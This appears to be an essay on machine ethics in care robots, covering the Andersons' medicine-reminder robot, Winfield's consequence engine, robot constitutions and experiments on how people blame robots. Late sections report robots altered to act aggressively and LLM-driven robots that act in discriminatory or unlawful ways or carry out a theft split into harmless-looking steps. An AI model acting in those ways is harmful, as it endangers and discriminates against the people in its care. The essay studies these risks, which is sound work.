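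If a patient refuses a tablet, calling a nurse might make the patient much happier (2 × 0.5 = 1) but would probably annoy the nurse slightly (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8), for a total of 0.2. Accepting the refusal might leave the patient slightly unhappy (−1 × 0.5 = −0.5), so Jeremy recommends the call. But if the call annoyed a second nurse as much as the first, its total would fall to −0.6, and Jeremy would recommend leaving the patient without her tablet. Most ethicists reject Bentham's theory for this sort of reason, because it lets benefits to several people outweigh what one person is owed. Jeremy has the same fault because it follows the theory faithfully.

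Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, describes further difficulties for top-down designs. Neither philosophers nor the public agree on which principles are right, and abstract principles are hard to apply to particular cases. Top-down designs also face a version of what AI researchers call the frame problem. Almost any new fact could matter morally, so nobody can list in advance all the facts a program should check. Misselhorn doesn't think these difficulties rule out top-down designs, since principles can still cover part of morality.

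Bottom-up designers do not have to state the principles. *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' *Scientific American* article about their work, mentions two early proposals. In 2005 Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki suggested that a program could search the web for what people have considered acceptable and answer new questions statistically. A year later Marcello Guarini suggested training neural networks on cases that people had already judged.

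A program that learns from common opinion will also learn common mistakes. A robot that learned on a ward where everyone hides tablets in food, for example, would learn to treat the practice as acceptable. Misselhorn adds that it is difficult to predict what such a system will do or to explain it afterwards, because no single component contains its morality. In 2019 she wanted to confine bottom-up systems to strictly controlled laboratories. Developers have since put language models, which learn from enormous numbers of examples, into robots that meet the public.

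### A principle from four refusals

The Andersons' best-known work starts with several duties instead of one. They borrow the idea of a prima facie duty from the philosopher W. D. Ross. Such a duty is binding unless a stronger one overrides it, as when someone breaks a trivial promise to prevent serious harm. Ross relied on intuition to judge which duty is stronger in a given case. The Andersons and Armen wanted a program to learn this from cases on which ethicists agree.

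Their program MedEthEx advises health workers on what to do when a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment. The health worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets separate scores for preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, in that order. A harm score of −2 means the option will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented, and 2 means it will probably prevent severe harm. Accepting a refusal scores 2 for autonomy if the patient's decision is fully autonomous, but only 1 if she is misinformed or under some pressure.

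The program learned from four cases. The last column subtracts the scores of the worse option from those of the better one.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Ethicists' verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would save his life, because of long-held religious beliefs | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | Accept | −4, −4, 3 |
| A medicine that only relieves symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | Accept | 0, −2, 2 |
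| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | Try again | 2, 2, −2 |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because he is depressed and resigned to being an outcast | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | Try again | 0, 4, −2 |

A simpler program would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the weighted scores. Anderson and colleagues say that weights are not expressive enough, and the table shows why. If the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy are *h*, *b* and *a*, the chemotherapy case requires 2*h* + 2*b* − 2*a* to be positive, so *h* + *b* must be greater than *a*. The antibiotic case requires 3*a* to be greater than 4(*h* + *b*), and therefore greater than 4*a*. This is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight, so no such set of weights can reproduce the ethicists' verdicts with these scores.

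The Andersons and Armen therefore used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules that fit every correct example and no incorrect one. They made the incorrect examples by swapping the two options in each case. The resulting rules set minimum values for the differences. Under one rule, an option is better if it scores at least 1 more for preventing harm and no more than 2 less for autonomy. That rule covers the chemotherapy case but not trying again in the antibiotic case, where the loss of autonomy is 3.

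Together, the rules mean that a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any failure to prevent harm or would severely damage the patient's welfare. The scoring system allows 18 cases of this kind, and the rules also gave the right answer in the 14 the program had not seen.

Learning from only four examples is impressive, but the test was less demanding than it sounds. An ethicist on the research team helped decide both the training verdicts and the right answers in the other cases. A person also has to make the most difficult judgment, whether a patient's refusal is fully autonomous, and enter the score. MedEthEx represents ethical considerations and reasons with them, so it is one of Moor's explicit ethical agents, but only as an adviser on a single question.

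### The robot that tells the nurse

The Andersons then put a principle of this kind into a Nao robot that reminded patients to take their medicine. The robot could find the patient, bring the medicine, talk to her and email an overseer. As far as the Andersons knew, it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions.

A doctor tells the robot when the medicine is due, how much harm a missed dose could do, how much good the medicine could do, and how long it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to be lost. The robot uses this information to update its scores as time passes. It reminds the patient when reminding becomes better than not reminding, and it notifies the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

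Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give a learned principle for the choice between notifying and not notifying. The scores for harm and autonomy run from −1 to 1, and those for benefit from −2 to 2. Notifying is better if its scores, minus those for not notifying, meet at least one of these conditions:

- The difference for preventing harm is at least 1.
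- The difference for benefit is at least 3.
- The differences are at least −1 for harm, −3 for benefit and −1 for autonomy.

Suppose a patient refuses a heart tablet due at eight. The doctor's estimates imply that the patient will begin to lose some benefit by half past eight and be at risk of harm from nine. These times are invented, but the scores follow the published scheme. Notifying the nurse always goes against the patient's wishes, so it scores −1 for autonomy, while not notifying scores 1.

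| Time | Notify (harm, benefit, autonomy) | Do not notify | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, −2 | The robot accepts the refusal |
| 8:30 | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | 0, 2, −2 | It still does not notify |
| 9:00 | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2, 2, −2 | It alerts the nurse |

At half past eight, the difference of 2 for benefit is too small to meet the second condition, and the difference of −2 for autonomy fails the third. At nine, the difference for harm reaches 2, which meets the first condition. A vitamin pill that offered at most 1 point of benefit and did no harm if missed would never lead to an alert. A painkiller worth 2 points might lead to one even if missing it carried no risk of harm, because the difference for benefit could reach 4.

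The numbers come from three sources. The ethicist and the learning program settled which duties to score and on what scale. The minimum values in the principle come from the ethicists' verdicts on the training cases. The scores at nine o'clock come from the doctor's estimates, which have the most effect on what the robot does that day. In the earlier example, the patient collapsed at ten. If the doctor had entered eleven as the time when harm became likely, the robot would have followed the same principle and alerted the nurse an hour too late.

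For this one tablet, the doctor's estimates and the fixed principle set the alert time before the patient says anything. A timer set for nine would behave the same way. Unlike the timer, the robot can identify the condition that led to the alert and the cases behind that condition. It also represents the duties and compares them, as Moor's explicit ethical agents do. But like the timer, it does not consider why the patient refuses.

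The robot also gives less protection to a fully autonomous refusal than MedEthEx did. In MedEthEx, such a refusal scored 2 for autonomy, which protected the man who refused antibiotics for religious reasons. The robot's scale stops at 1, so if he refused his tablets and would be harmed as a result, the robot would tell the nurse whatever his reasons were. One possible defence is that a nurse who hears about the refusal can still respect it, whereas a health worker who tries again is already putting pressure on the patient. But a patient who asks for privacy may find telling the nurse just as intrusive.

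The Andersons also describe a day in the life of Ethel, an imagined care robot with more tasks. A resident who is busy talking postpones his medicine, and Ethel accepts this because little is at stake. When he ignores a second reminder and will soon be in pain, the robot fetches a nurse. Between the reminders, Ethel fetches a book for someone else. The principle is supposed to pick the best action at each moment, not only forbid bad ones.

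A real robot needs more duties for this. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) presents a version with six actions and seven duties. The table shows the scores at one moment, leaving out three duties on which every action scores 0.

| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
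| Remind the patient | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If the robot added up the scores, charging, reminding and looking for a task would tie at −1. The learned principle breaks the tie in favour of the reminder. The need for a principle is clearer here than in the case of a single tablet, because the robot's engineers could hardly list every combination of scores beforehand.

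### Whose values the robot should learn

The Andersons rely on agreement among ethicists. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) think ethicists are more likely to agree about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat each other. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons don't want machines to act on their own. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that not acting is also a moral decision. But a robot that hands a disputed case to a nurse isn't ignoring it, so the Andersons' rule is workable wherever a nurse is available.

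Misselhorn objects to the reliance on ethicists. She doubts that anyone is an expert in ethics the way doctors are experts in medicine, and she thinks the people who receive care should decide which values matter in it. She also argues that three duties leave out a lot, such as dignity, privacy and the difference between physical health and mental well-being. Finally, she criticizes the robot for treating all patients alike, since the program learns during its design but the finished principle doesn't adapt to individual patients.

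The Andersons' system starts from established principles of medical ethics, and their program learned from examples how to balance these principles against each other. Misselhorn calls the system top-down because it starts from principles, and she links its shortcomings to that design. Because the program learned from examples, the label describes the finished robot better than it describes how the Andersons made it.

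Her own proposal is a hybrid. Researchers would first interview elderly people to find out which values matter to them in care, and then write scenarios in which these values conflict. A new user would say what the robot should do in each scenario, and the robot would build a profile of how she ranks the values. It would keep adjusting the profile as she commented on its decisions. If a patient sits still for a long time, for instance, the robot would check sooner on one who is afraid of falling ill unnoticed than on one who values her independence.

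This would respect patients more than a single principle for everybody. It also makes the robot depend on what patients say they want, and Misselhorn recognizes that some old people believe they deserve little care. She hopes that group discussions and careful interviews will reveal such cases. But the robot would continue to learn from each user afterwards, when no interviewer is there. A patient who becomes depressed and keeps telling the robot to leave her alone would gradually train it to stop checking on her. The fixed part of the design would therefore need a minimum of protection that no profile could remove, and choosing this minimum raises the same disagreement about values that the hybrid was meant to avoid.

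### A robot that looks ahead

The Andersons' robot relies on a doctor to predict the consequences of a missed dose. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and his colleagues built a robot that makes its own predictions. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call the mechanism a consequence engine. It contains a simulation of the robot, its surroundings and anyone else who is moving nearby, and it repeats this loop every half second:

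1. A tracking system supplies the current position and direction of the robot and of the others.
2. For each action that the robot could take next, the simulator works out what would happen to everyone over the following ten seconds.
3. The robot scores how dangerous each outcome would be, both for itself and for the others.
4. A rule uses these scores to choose among the actions.
5. The robot starts to carry out the chosen action, and the loop begins again from new positions.

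The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so it can simulate 300 seconds of events in half a second, enough for about 30 actions at ten seconds each.

Winfield and colleagues explain the rule by imagining a robot and a person both heading towards a hole. A danger score of 0 means safe and 10 means fatal.

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | What happens |
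|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and right and bumps into her, although this puts both at some risk. Winfield and colleagues note that the rule closely resembles Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids robots to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. They don't claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

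### One rescue, and then two

They tested the rule with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena about two metres across. The hole was only a square in the computer's map. Robot A, which had the consequence engine, had to cross the arena to a goal. Robot H stood in for the human and could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole.

When A was alone, it steered around the hole every time. In the next trial, H headed straight for the hole. A left its route and moved into H's path, so H turned away to avoid a collision. A then continued to its goal. A saved H in every run.

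Winfield and colleagues then added a third robot, H2, and set both H and H2 moving towards the hole from the same distance. Robot A often had time to save one of them. Winfield gives the results of 33 runs in a blog post, *On internal models part 2 ethical robot* (2014).

| Robots saved | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

The videos showed why A failed so often. It set off towards one robot, turned towards the other when it detected that one was in danger too, and lost so much time that it reached neither. Winfield calls this dithering. The consequence engine starts afresh every half second and keeps no record of the rescue already under way, so a tiny change in position can reverse the choice. A's successes depended largely on chance. In some runs, one robot started slightly earlier or closer, and A was already on its way before it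 detected the second danger.

Although starting afresh made double rescues unreliable, it helped make single rescues reliable. The simulation wrongly assumed that H would travel in a perfectly straight line, and frequent updates corrected the error.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they thought ethicists should decide this, not engineers. They are right that whether a robot should save a child before an adult is an ethical question, but few would dispute that saving either of two similar robots is better than saving neither. They could have added a rule that made A finish the rescue it had started, without deciding whose life matters more. A reader of the blog pointed out that Asimov had already thought of this. In *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot facing two equally bad options picks one at random and sticks to it.

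Winfield's robot predicts what will happen to people but doesn't take into account what they want. If a patient who knew the risks decided to cross the room without her walking frame, a robot following the rule would get in her way. The Andersons' robot would consider her wishes but can't predict a fall. A good care robot would need to do both, and would also have to determine how much danger a competent adult may choose for herself.

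In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield describes his robot's ethics as consequentialist. He thinks this is the practical choice because a simulation can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot with an ethics of duty or virtue. The Andersons' use of duties suggests that he is too pessimistic about duty, at least for a few duties in a narrow setting. Winfield's robot barely qualifies as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's scheme, because it represents danger to others separately from danger to itself and gives priority to danger to others. But Moor also expects an explicit agent to work out what to do when considerations conflict, and the robot often could not do this in the two-robot trial.

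### Proving that the rule works

Engineers can check such a simple rule thoroughly. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a model of the consequence engine in a small programming language that puts individuals, and then outcomes, in order of priority. The researchers used model checking, which examines every state a system can reach rather than a sample of test runs. They confirmed that the model chooses actions that keep humans out of danger whenever it can.

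The proof covers only the model and the priorities someone has given it. It cannot show that the priorities are good or that a sensor will detect a person in time. The researchers also say that their language is too simple for many home situations, particularly where privacy conflicts with a need to report something. The medicine robot faces this conflict whenever a patient asks it not to tell the nurse.

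### How a helpful robot becomes a harmful one

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two physical robots with even limited moral principles, the Andersons' and Winfield's own. By then, Winfield had begun to worry about what else such robots could do.

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) started with a robot that watched a person choose between buttons, predicted which one she would press, and waved its arms to warn her if she was about to make a mistake. In three experiments, they showed that it was easy to modify an ethical robot to behave competitively or even aggressively. They argue that this will always be possible, because a robot that can work out how to protect someone's interests has the knowledge it needs to damage them.

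A robot that chooses by predicting consequences seems able to use the same predictions to prevent harm or to cause it. The prediction that a missed tablet will harm a patient is equally useful for either purpose, depending on what the robot is programmed to do. A nurse's training would also help her to poison someone, but others can't simply edit her conscience. Whoever controls a robot's software can change its aims, possibly in many robots at once.

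It is less clear that ethical robots make matters worse overall, as Vanderelst and Winfield fear they will without new laws. A malicious engineer can build a harmful robot without using someone else's ethical one. The danger is greatest if care homes trust robots because of their ethical programming and stop checking whether anyone has altered it. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineers can't prevent such misuse by themselves, so legislation must.

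### Written constitutions for robots

The Andersons' robot and Winfield's each chose among a few possible actions by comparing a few numbers. A robot directed by a language model can receive almost any request in ordinary words and plan its own steps. Its designers can't assign scores to every action because they don't know what the actions will be.

Avoiding collisions isn't enough to make such a robot safe either. It could put a bottle of bleach down gently but within a toddler's reach. Roboticists call protection against such dangers semantic safety, because it depends on what things are and what they are for. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, introduces ASIMOV, a large collection of test material that includes both text and images. The researchers use it to test how well several popular models recognize such dangers,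 and whether a constitution improves their answers.

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a model uses to decide what a robot should do. Asimov's laws are a very short example. The DeepMind researchers prefer to generate constitutions from data. They show a model undesirable situations, have it write rules to counter them, and have it summarize these rules into a shorter list. They then amend the list automatically, and one method for this uses counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a situation. They report that amendments can make models' answers match the benchmark's more often, whether people or models wrote the original rules.

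An invented example shows why a rule might need amending. A model that has seen a patient miss her heart tablet could write "Make sure that patients take their medicine." That rule gives the wrong answer if the patient knows the risks and has decided to stop treatment. A better rule would be "Help patients to take their medicine, but respect an informed refusal." MedEthEx learned almost the same rule from the ethicists' verdicts on the antibiotic and the chemotherapy.

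Both methods derive rules from cases and apply them to new cases, so they are bottom-up in origin and top-down in use. The constitution can cover far more situations, because a model can write rules about anything it can describe. The advantage of MedEthEx is that its rules leave nothing to interpretation, because they only compare numbers, such as whether a difference is at least 1. By contrast, someone has to decide whether a refusal is "informed", and in a robot with a constitution the language model decides. The researchers found that amending tends to make constitutions more general. General rules miss fewer cases but leave the model more to interpret, which brings back Misselhorn's problem of applying an abstract principle to a particular patient.

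A good result on ASIMOV would also leave some doubts. If models help produce both the rules and the questions, the rules may do well partly because they share the questions' blind spots. And a model that correctly answers that nobody should leave bleach near a toddler may still fail to detect that the bottle in the robot's gripper contains bleach.

A robot with a constitution has its principles in writing, but it is an explicit ethical agent only if those principles affect what it does. Engineers can check by changing a rule and seeing whether the robot's choices change. If the choices stay the same, they come from habits it acquired in training, and the constitution only describes how its makers hope it will behave.

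### Discrimination and unlawful requests

Winfield's rule protects any human the robot detects, so its fairness depends on how fairly the robot detects people. Hundt and colleagues, in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), cite an earlier study that found a program for robots identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. A robot using that program could follow a rule to rescue humans and still leave some people in danger more often than others.

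That study's tasks were quite unlike a robot's normal work with people, so Hundt and colleagues tested language models on more realistic ones, using established methods for connecting such models to robots. The tasks included choosing how close to stand to someone, which facial expression to show, whom to rescue and whom to help at home. They also tested whether the models recognized when a request was unsafe in context. They conclude that robots directed by these models risk acting in discriminatory, violent and unlawful ways, and they call for systematic, routine risk assessments.

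This kind of discrimination is hard to detect on a ward. Suppose a robot stands slightly further away from patients of one religion, or takes a little longer to answer their calls. The robot could give an acceptable reason for each decision, so the pattern might appear only if someone compares many decisions about patients who differ only in religion. The Andersons' robot could not have treated patients differently because of their religion, since nothing in its scores represented it. A language model learns from human writing, which is full of associations about religion, and it can infer a patient's background from her name.

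Violent and unlawful requests raise a different problem, because a more flexible robot can carry out more of them. A robot with six possible actions can't help a visitor steal from a patient, whatever he says to it, but one that can plan its own steps could if it doesn't recognize the theft. It has to recognize the theft even if the visitor divides the request into harmless-looking parts, such as opening a drawer, picking up a purse and bringing it to the door. Developers replace their models often, so passing a test of this ability once is weak evidence that the robot's next version would pass.

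Designers can remove some of these choices from the model. ElliQ, a companion robot for older people that looks like a desk lamp, can keep track of a user's medicines and notify a caregiver if the user isn't feeling well. But *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) reports that it cannot access financial data, even if someone asks it to. In this respect ElliQ is an implicit ethical agent, and a reliable one, because no one can persuade it to use an ability it doesn't have. This kind of limit can't settle how unwell a user has to be before the robot should tell a caregiver against her wishes, so somebody still has to choose a threshold, as the Andersons did, or leave the judgement to the model.

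## How people judge and blame robots

No matter who decides when a companion robot should call a caregiver, the people around the robot will judge the result. The user may feel that it should not have called without telling her, while her son may think that it called far too late. Psychologists use the term perceived moral agency for how far people see a machine as a moral agent, and they can study this without settling whether the machine is one. Some of the philosophical arguments depend on their findings. Danaher's retribution gap, for example, rests partly on a prediction about whom people will want to punish when a robot does harm.

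### What the questions measure

The most direct measure is a questionnaire that the communication researcher Jaime Banks published in 2019. People rate how far they agree with statements about a particular machine. Some statements concern morality, such as whether the machine has a sense of right and wrong. Others concern dependency, such as whether it can do only what people have programmed it to do. A nurse might think that the medicine robot follows good moral rules, but only because a programmer wrote them. She would then rate it as highly moral and completely dependent, and it isn't obvious whether she sees it as a moral agent.

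Most researchers ask about a single act instead. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) distinguishes evaluations of something as good or bad from judgements about norms, wrongness and blame. Norm judgements concern what an agent may or should do, wrongness judgements concern the act it chose, and blame judgements concern the agent itself, so they also depend on its knowledge and reasons. For this reason, Scheutz and Malle ask about wrongness and blame as well as permissibility. In standard experiments on moral dilemmas, participants say only which action is acceptable, which reveals their principles but not how they judge someone who has already acted.

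Suppose the medicine robot gives a patient a tablet she is allergic to because a doctor forgot to record the allergy. The patient's daughter could say, without contradicting herself, that nobody should give her mother that tablet, that the robot did something wrong, and that it deserves no blame. Researchers might conclude that she sees the robot as a moral agent if they asked her only about wrongness, and that she doesn't if they asked only about blame.

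Even on a single scale, a blame rating of zero can mean either that the participant thinks the robot behaved well or that they think blaming a robot makes no sense. Researchers can find out which by asking people to explain their ratings or by interviewing them at length. But interviews are slow and somebody has to classify the answers, so large studies tend to rely on numerical ratings, whose meaning is less certain.

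### Robovie's miscount

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) interviewed 40 undergraduates after each had spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanlike robot from a Japanese research institute. The robot's script included a walk to an aquarium, a short lesson about bonsai trees, a compliment and a joke, according to *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013). A researcher in another room secretly controlled the robot, which seemed to be acting by itself.

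The student then had two minutes to find objects from a list, and would win 20 dollars for finding at least seven. Every student found enough, but Robovie said they had found only five and would not get the prize. The University of Washington, where several of the researchers worked, reports that most students argued with the robot and that some accused it of lying or cheating.

In 50-minute interviews, 26 of the 40 students (65 per cent) attributed some moral accountability to Robovie. On average, they considered the robot less accountable than a person in its place but more accountable than a vending machine. The interviews also covered mental and emotional states, justice and free will.

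Kahn and colleagues discuss these results in terms of a new ontological category, meaning that people may think of such robots as neither living beings nor ordinary objects. Bonnefon et al. (2024), in *The moral psychology of artificial intelligence*, similarly suggest that intelligent machines are an addition to the humans, animals and supernatural beings that moral psychologists used to study. But an average level of blame between that for a person and that for a vending machine doesn't show that anyone has an intermediate category in mind. If 26 students had blamed Robovie as much as a person, and the other 14 had blamed it only as much as a vending machine, the average would also have been in between.

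The robot's conversation also depended on a hidden human operator, so the students may have responded to signs of understanding that came from the operator. The study shows how people treat a robot that seems to understand them. No robot in 2012 could have managed the whole conversation alone, but one with a current language model could probably handle most of it.

The experiment's strength is that the students lost something, or at least believed they had. They got angry with a robot in front of them before anyone asked them whether robots can be accountable. Nearly all later experiments gave this up to include many more participants.

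### A train in a coal mine

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues adapted the trolley problem, a dilemma in which someone can save several people from a runaway vehicle by sacrificing one. In their version, a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is checking the rails in a coal mine and notices that a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will hit a wall, killing all four. Switching the train to a side rail would save them but kill one miner who is working there and cannot hear it coming. Participants learn whether the repairman or the robot switched the train, and then judge the decision.

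The first two experiments, which the group published in 2015, had 316 participants in all. As *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* summarizes them, participants considered the sacrifice more permissible for the robot than for the human, and far fewer called it morally wrong when the robot made it. They blamed the human much more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot almost equally for both.

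The group calls this the human–robot asymmetry. It compares two differences, and one can write it as

asymmetry = (*H*₁ − *H*₀) − (*R*₁ − *R*₀)

where *H* is the average blame for the human, *R* is the average blame for the robot, and 1 and 0 stand for acting and not acting. The asymmetry can therefore be large even if people blame the robot less than the human in both cases, as long as acting adds more to the human's blame. It doesn't follow from a large value that people are stricter with robots. Nor does it follow that anyone thinks a robot has a duty to sacrifice the one miner, though the answers about permissibility pointed in that direction.

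### The same robot with a different face

Participants in these experiments only read about the robot, so each could imagine a different one. For *Which Robot Am I Thinking About* (2016), Malle and Scheutz worked with the designer Jodi Forlizzi and the psychologist John Voiklis to control what participants pictured. They added drawings of a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot, a human repairman, or a stationary computer that the story called an artificial intelligence. The story was the same for both robots. Participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and rated blame on a slider from none to the most possible.

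The table compares the human with the mechanical robot or, in the text-only case, with a robot that participants did not see. The first row covers only stories with neutral wording, and the last column gives the result of the formula above.

| Experiment | Human: acts / does not act | Robot: acts / does not act | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (633 participants, pictures) | 47.9 / 27.8 | 24.0 / 31.4 | 27.5 |
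| Second (941 participants, pictures) | Acting adds 18.1 | Acting adds 13.4 | 4.7 |
| Third (423 participants), text only | 53.0 / 22.3 | 26.4 / 26.4 | 30.7 |
| Third, with one picture | 49.9 / 32.2 | 33.6 / 38.7 | 22.8 |

In the first and third experiments, participants judged the humanoid robot and the computer much as they judged the human, and blamed only the mechanical robot more for standing by than for acting. Malle and Scheutz conclude that appearance affects people's moral judgements of robots, and suggest that the picture of a mechanical robot makes people think of something more rational and less prone to guilt. In his slides *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines* (2019), Malle says that certain cues lead people to infer human qualities in machines. A humanlike body could be one such cue.

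The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The researchers reported that their second and largest experiment failed to replicate the asymmetry. In the first, the direct comparison between the two robots gave a p-value of 0.11, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about one such experiment in nine. Researchers usually want less than one in twenty. The mechanical robot differed significantly from the human and the humanoid robot did not, but that doesn't show that the two robots differed from each other.

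In the third experiment, the asymmetry had a p-value of 0.08 with pictures. The reported p-value for the text-only version is 0.031, but the test statistic gives that value only in a one-sided test, which counts differences only in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.06.

The asymmetry also depended on wording. In the first experiment, it disappeared when the story said that the robot might "direct the train toward the single miner" rather than that it might switch the train to a side rail. The asymmetry also appeared only for blame. Most participants were reluctant to call either decision morally wrong, whether a human or a robot made it, presumably because there is a good reason for each.

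Laakasuo et al. (2021) also compared identical choices by humans and by different robots, and found that participants rated the choices of humanlike robots as less moral than those of humans or of robots that looked less human. They relate this to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel about robots that look almost but not quite human. This finding can be consistent with the mine experiments, in which people blamed the humanoid robot, like the human, more for acting than for standing by. People could judge all of a humanlike robot's choices more harshly and still think that acting was worse than standing by.

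### The people who gave no blame

Malle and Scheutz asked participants to explain their answers, which let them identify those who refused to treat a machine as a moral agent. In the first experiment, 16.9 per cent rejected the idea that an artificial agent's decision could be morally wrong, and 35.5 per cent rejected the idea of blaming one. Fewer participants refused in the third experiment, but again about twice as many rejected blame as rejected wrongness. Some people were apparently willing to judge the machine's action without blaming the machine, which is roughly the distinction Floridi and Sanders draw between accountability and responsibility.

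Many who refused also set the blame slider to zero, which changes what the averages mean. In the first row of the table, the robot received only 3.6 points more blame than the human for standing by but 23.9 points less for acting, so the asymmetry seems to come mainly from people blaming the human for the sacrifice. Suppose that 35 per cent of those who judged the robot gave it zero on principle. The average among everyone else would then be about 48 for standing by and 37 for acting. The robot would receive 20 points more than the human for standing by and only 11 fewer for acting, so the asymmetry would come mainly from people blaming the robot for doing nothing. The assumption is extreme, since not everyone who refused chose zero, but it shows how much the result depends on zeros from people who were not judging the decision.

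The participants' other ratings didn't match their blame either. They blamed the human more for switching the train, yet rated him as more intelligent and trustworthy if he did. People can evidently blame someone for an action and still prefer to have that person around in an emergency. A hospital that measured only how much its patients trusted a robot would learn little about whether they would blame it.

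### What survived

American films and news might have shaped participants' ideas of robots, so Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz compared American and Japanese participants in two experiments in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021). In both countries, participants blamed a robot more than a human for failing to intervene. Judgements of wrongness again differed from judgements of blame. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* cites work by Komatsu in which neither the type of agent nor its choice affected whether people thought it had done wrong. Taken alone, the wrongness results would suggest that people apply the same norms to humans and robots.

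*People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, *Cognition*, 2025) reports a large series of such experiments. People had broadly similar norms for humans and robots, which undermines much of the original claim that robots have a special obligation to sacrifice one person for many. But people still blamed a human less than a robot for refusing to make the sacrifice.

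One explanation for the asymmetry is that people sympathize with a human who faces an impossible decision. They can imagine standing at the switch, unable to bring themselves to kill someone, but they may not imagine a robot freezing in the same way. The researchers found only mixed support for this explanation. If it is right, the asymmetry reflects mercy towards humans more than what people demand of robots. It would also fit the results for the humanoid robot in the earlier experiments, since people may find it easier to sympathize with something that has a face.

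### Saving the innocent

In the mine dilemma, doing nothing is always an option, so it is hard to tell whether people want robots to save as many lives as possible or just dislike robots that stand by. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, by a team that includes Michael Laakasuo, removed that option. In its eight experiments, 3,752 participants judged a robot or a human that had to choose whom to rescue. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes the dilemma as an emergency at sea caused by two drunk people, in which the rescuer can save either those two or one innocent victim.

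Participants thought better of a robot lifeguard when it saved one innocent person than when it saved the two people who had caused the accident. A web survey with about 19,000 participants gave the same result. When everyone in the water was equally culpable, participants preferred the robot to save two people rather than one. They accepted either choice from human lifeguards.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply want robots to be utilitarian, that is, to produce the best total outcome. It fits better with the later findings from the mine, where people also allowed a human more latitude than a robot in a situation with no good answer. But the standard they set for the robot would be difficult to meet. Participants learn from the story who is guilty, whereas a lifeguard robot would have to find out within seconds who had been drinking and who had been steering, and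 it would leave two people to drown if it was mistaken.

People do not always judge humans more leniently than machines for the same kind of choice. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes another of Malle's experiments, in which a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent must either launch a strike that may kill a child or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. Participants blamed the human much more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the machines about equally for both. In the mine, by contrast, acting increased a human's blame. The most likely reason for the change is that a pilot belongs to a military chain of command that expects him to launch the strike, whereas participants may not have thought of a machine as a subordinate with orders to follow.

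According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but reject the same decision by a machine, even when the reasons and consequences are identical. Yet they allow both human and robot nurses to disobey an order that might violate a patient's autonomy. They would presumably object to a robot that forced a tablet on a patient, but not to one that refused an order to hide a tablet in her food.

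In 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in which people were averse to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, even when the decisions turned out well. They linked this aversion to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor fully feel. They tried to reduce it in several ways, including limiting the machine to giving advice, but it proved hard to remove.

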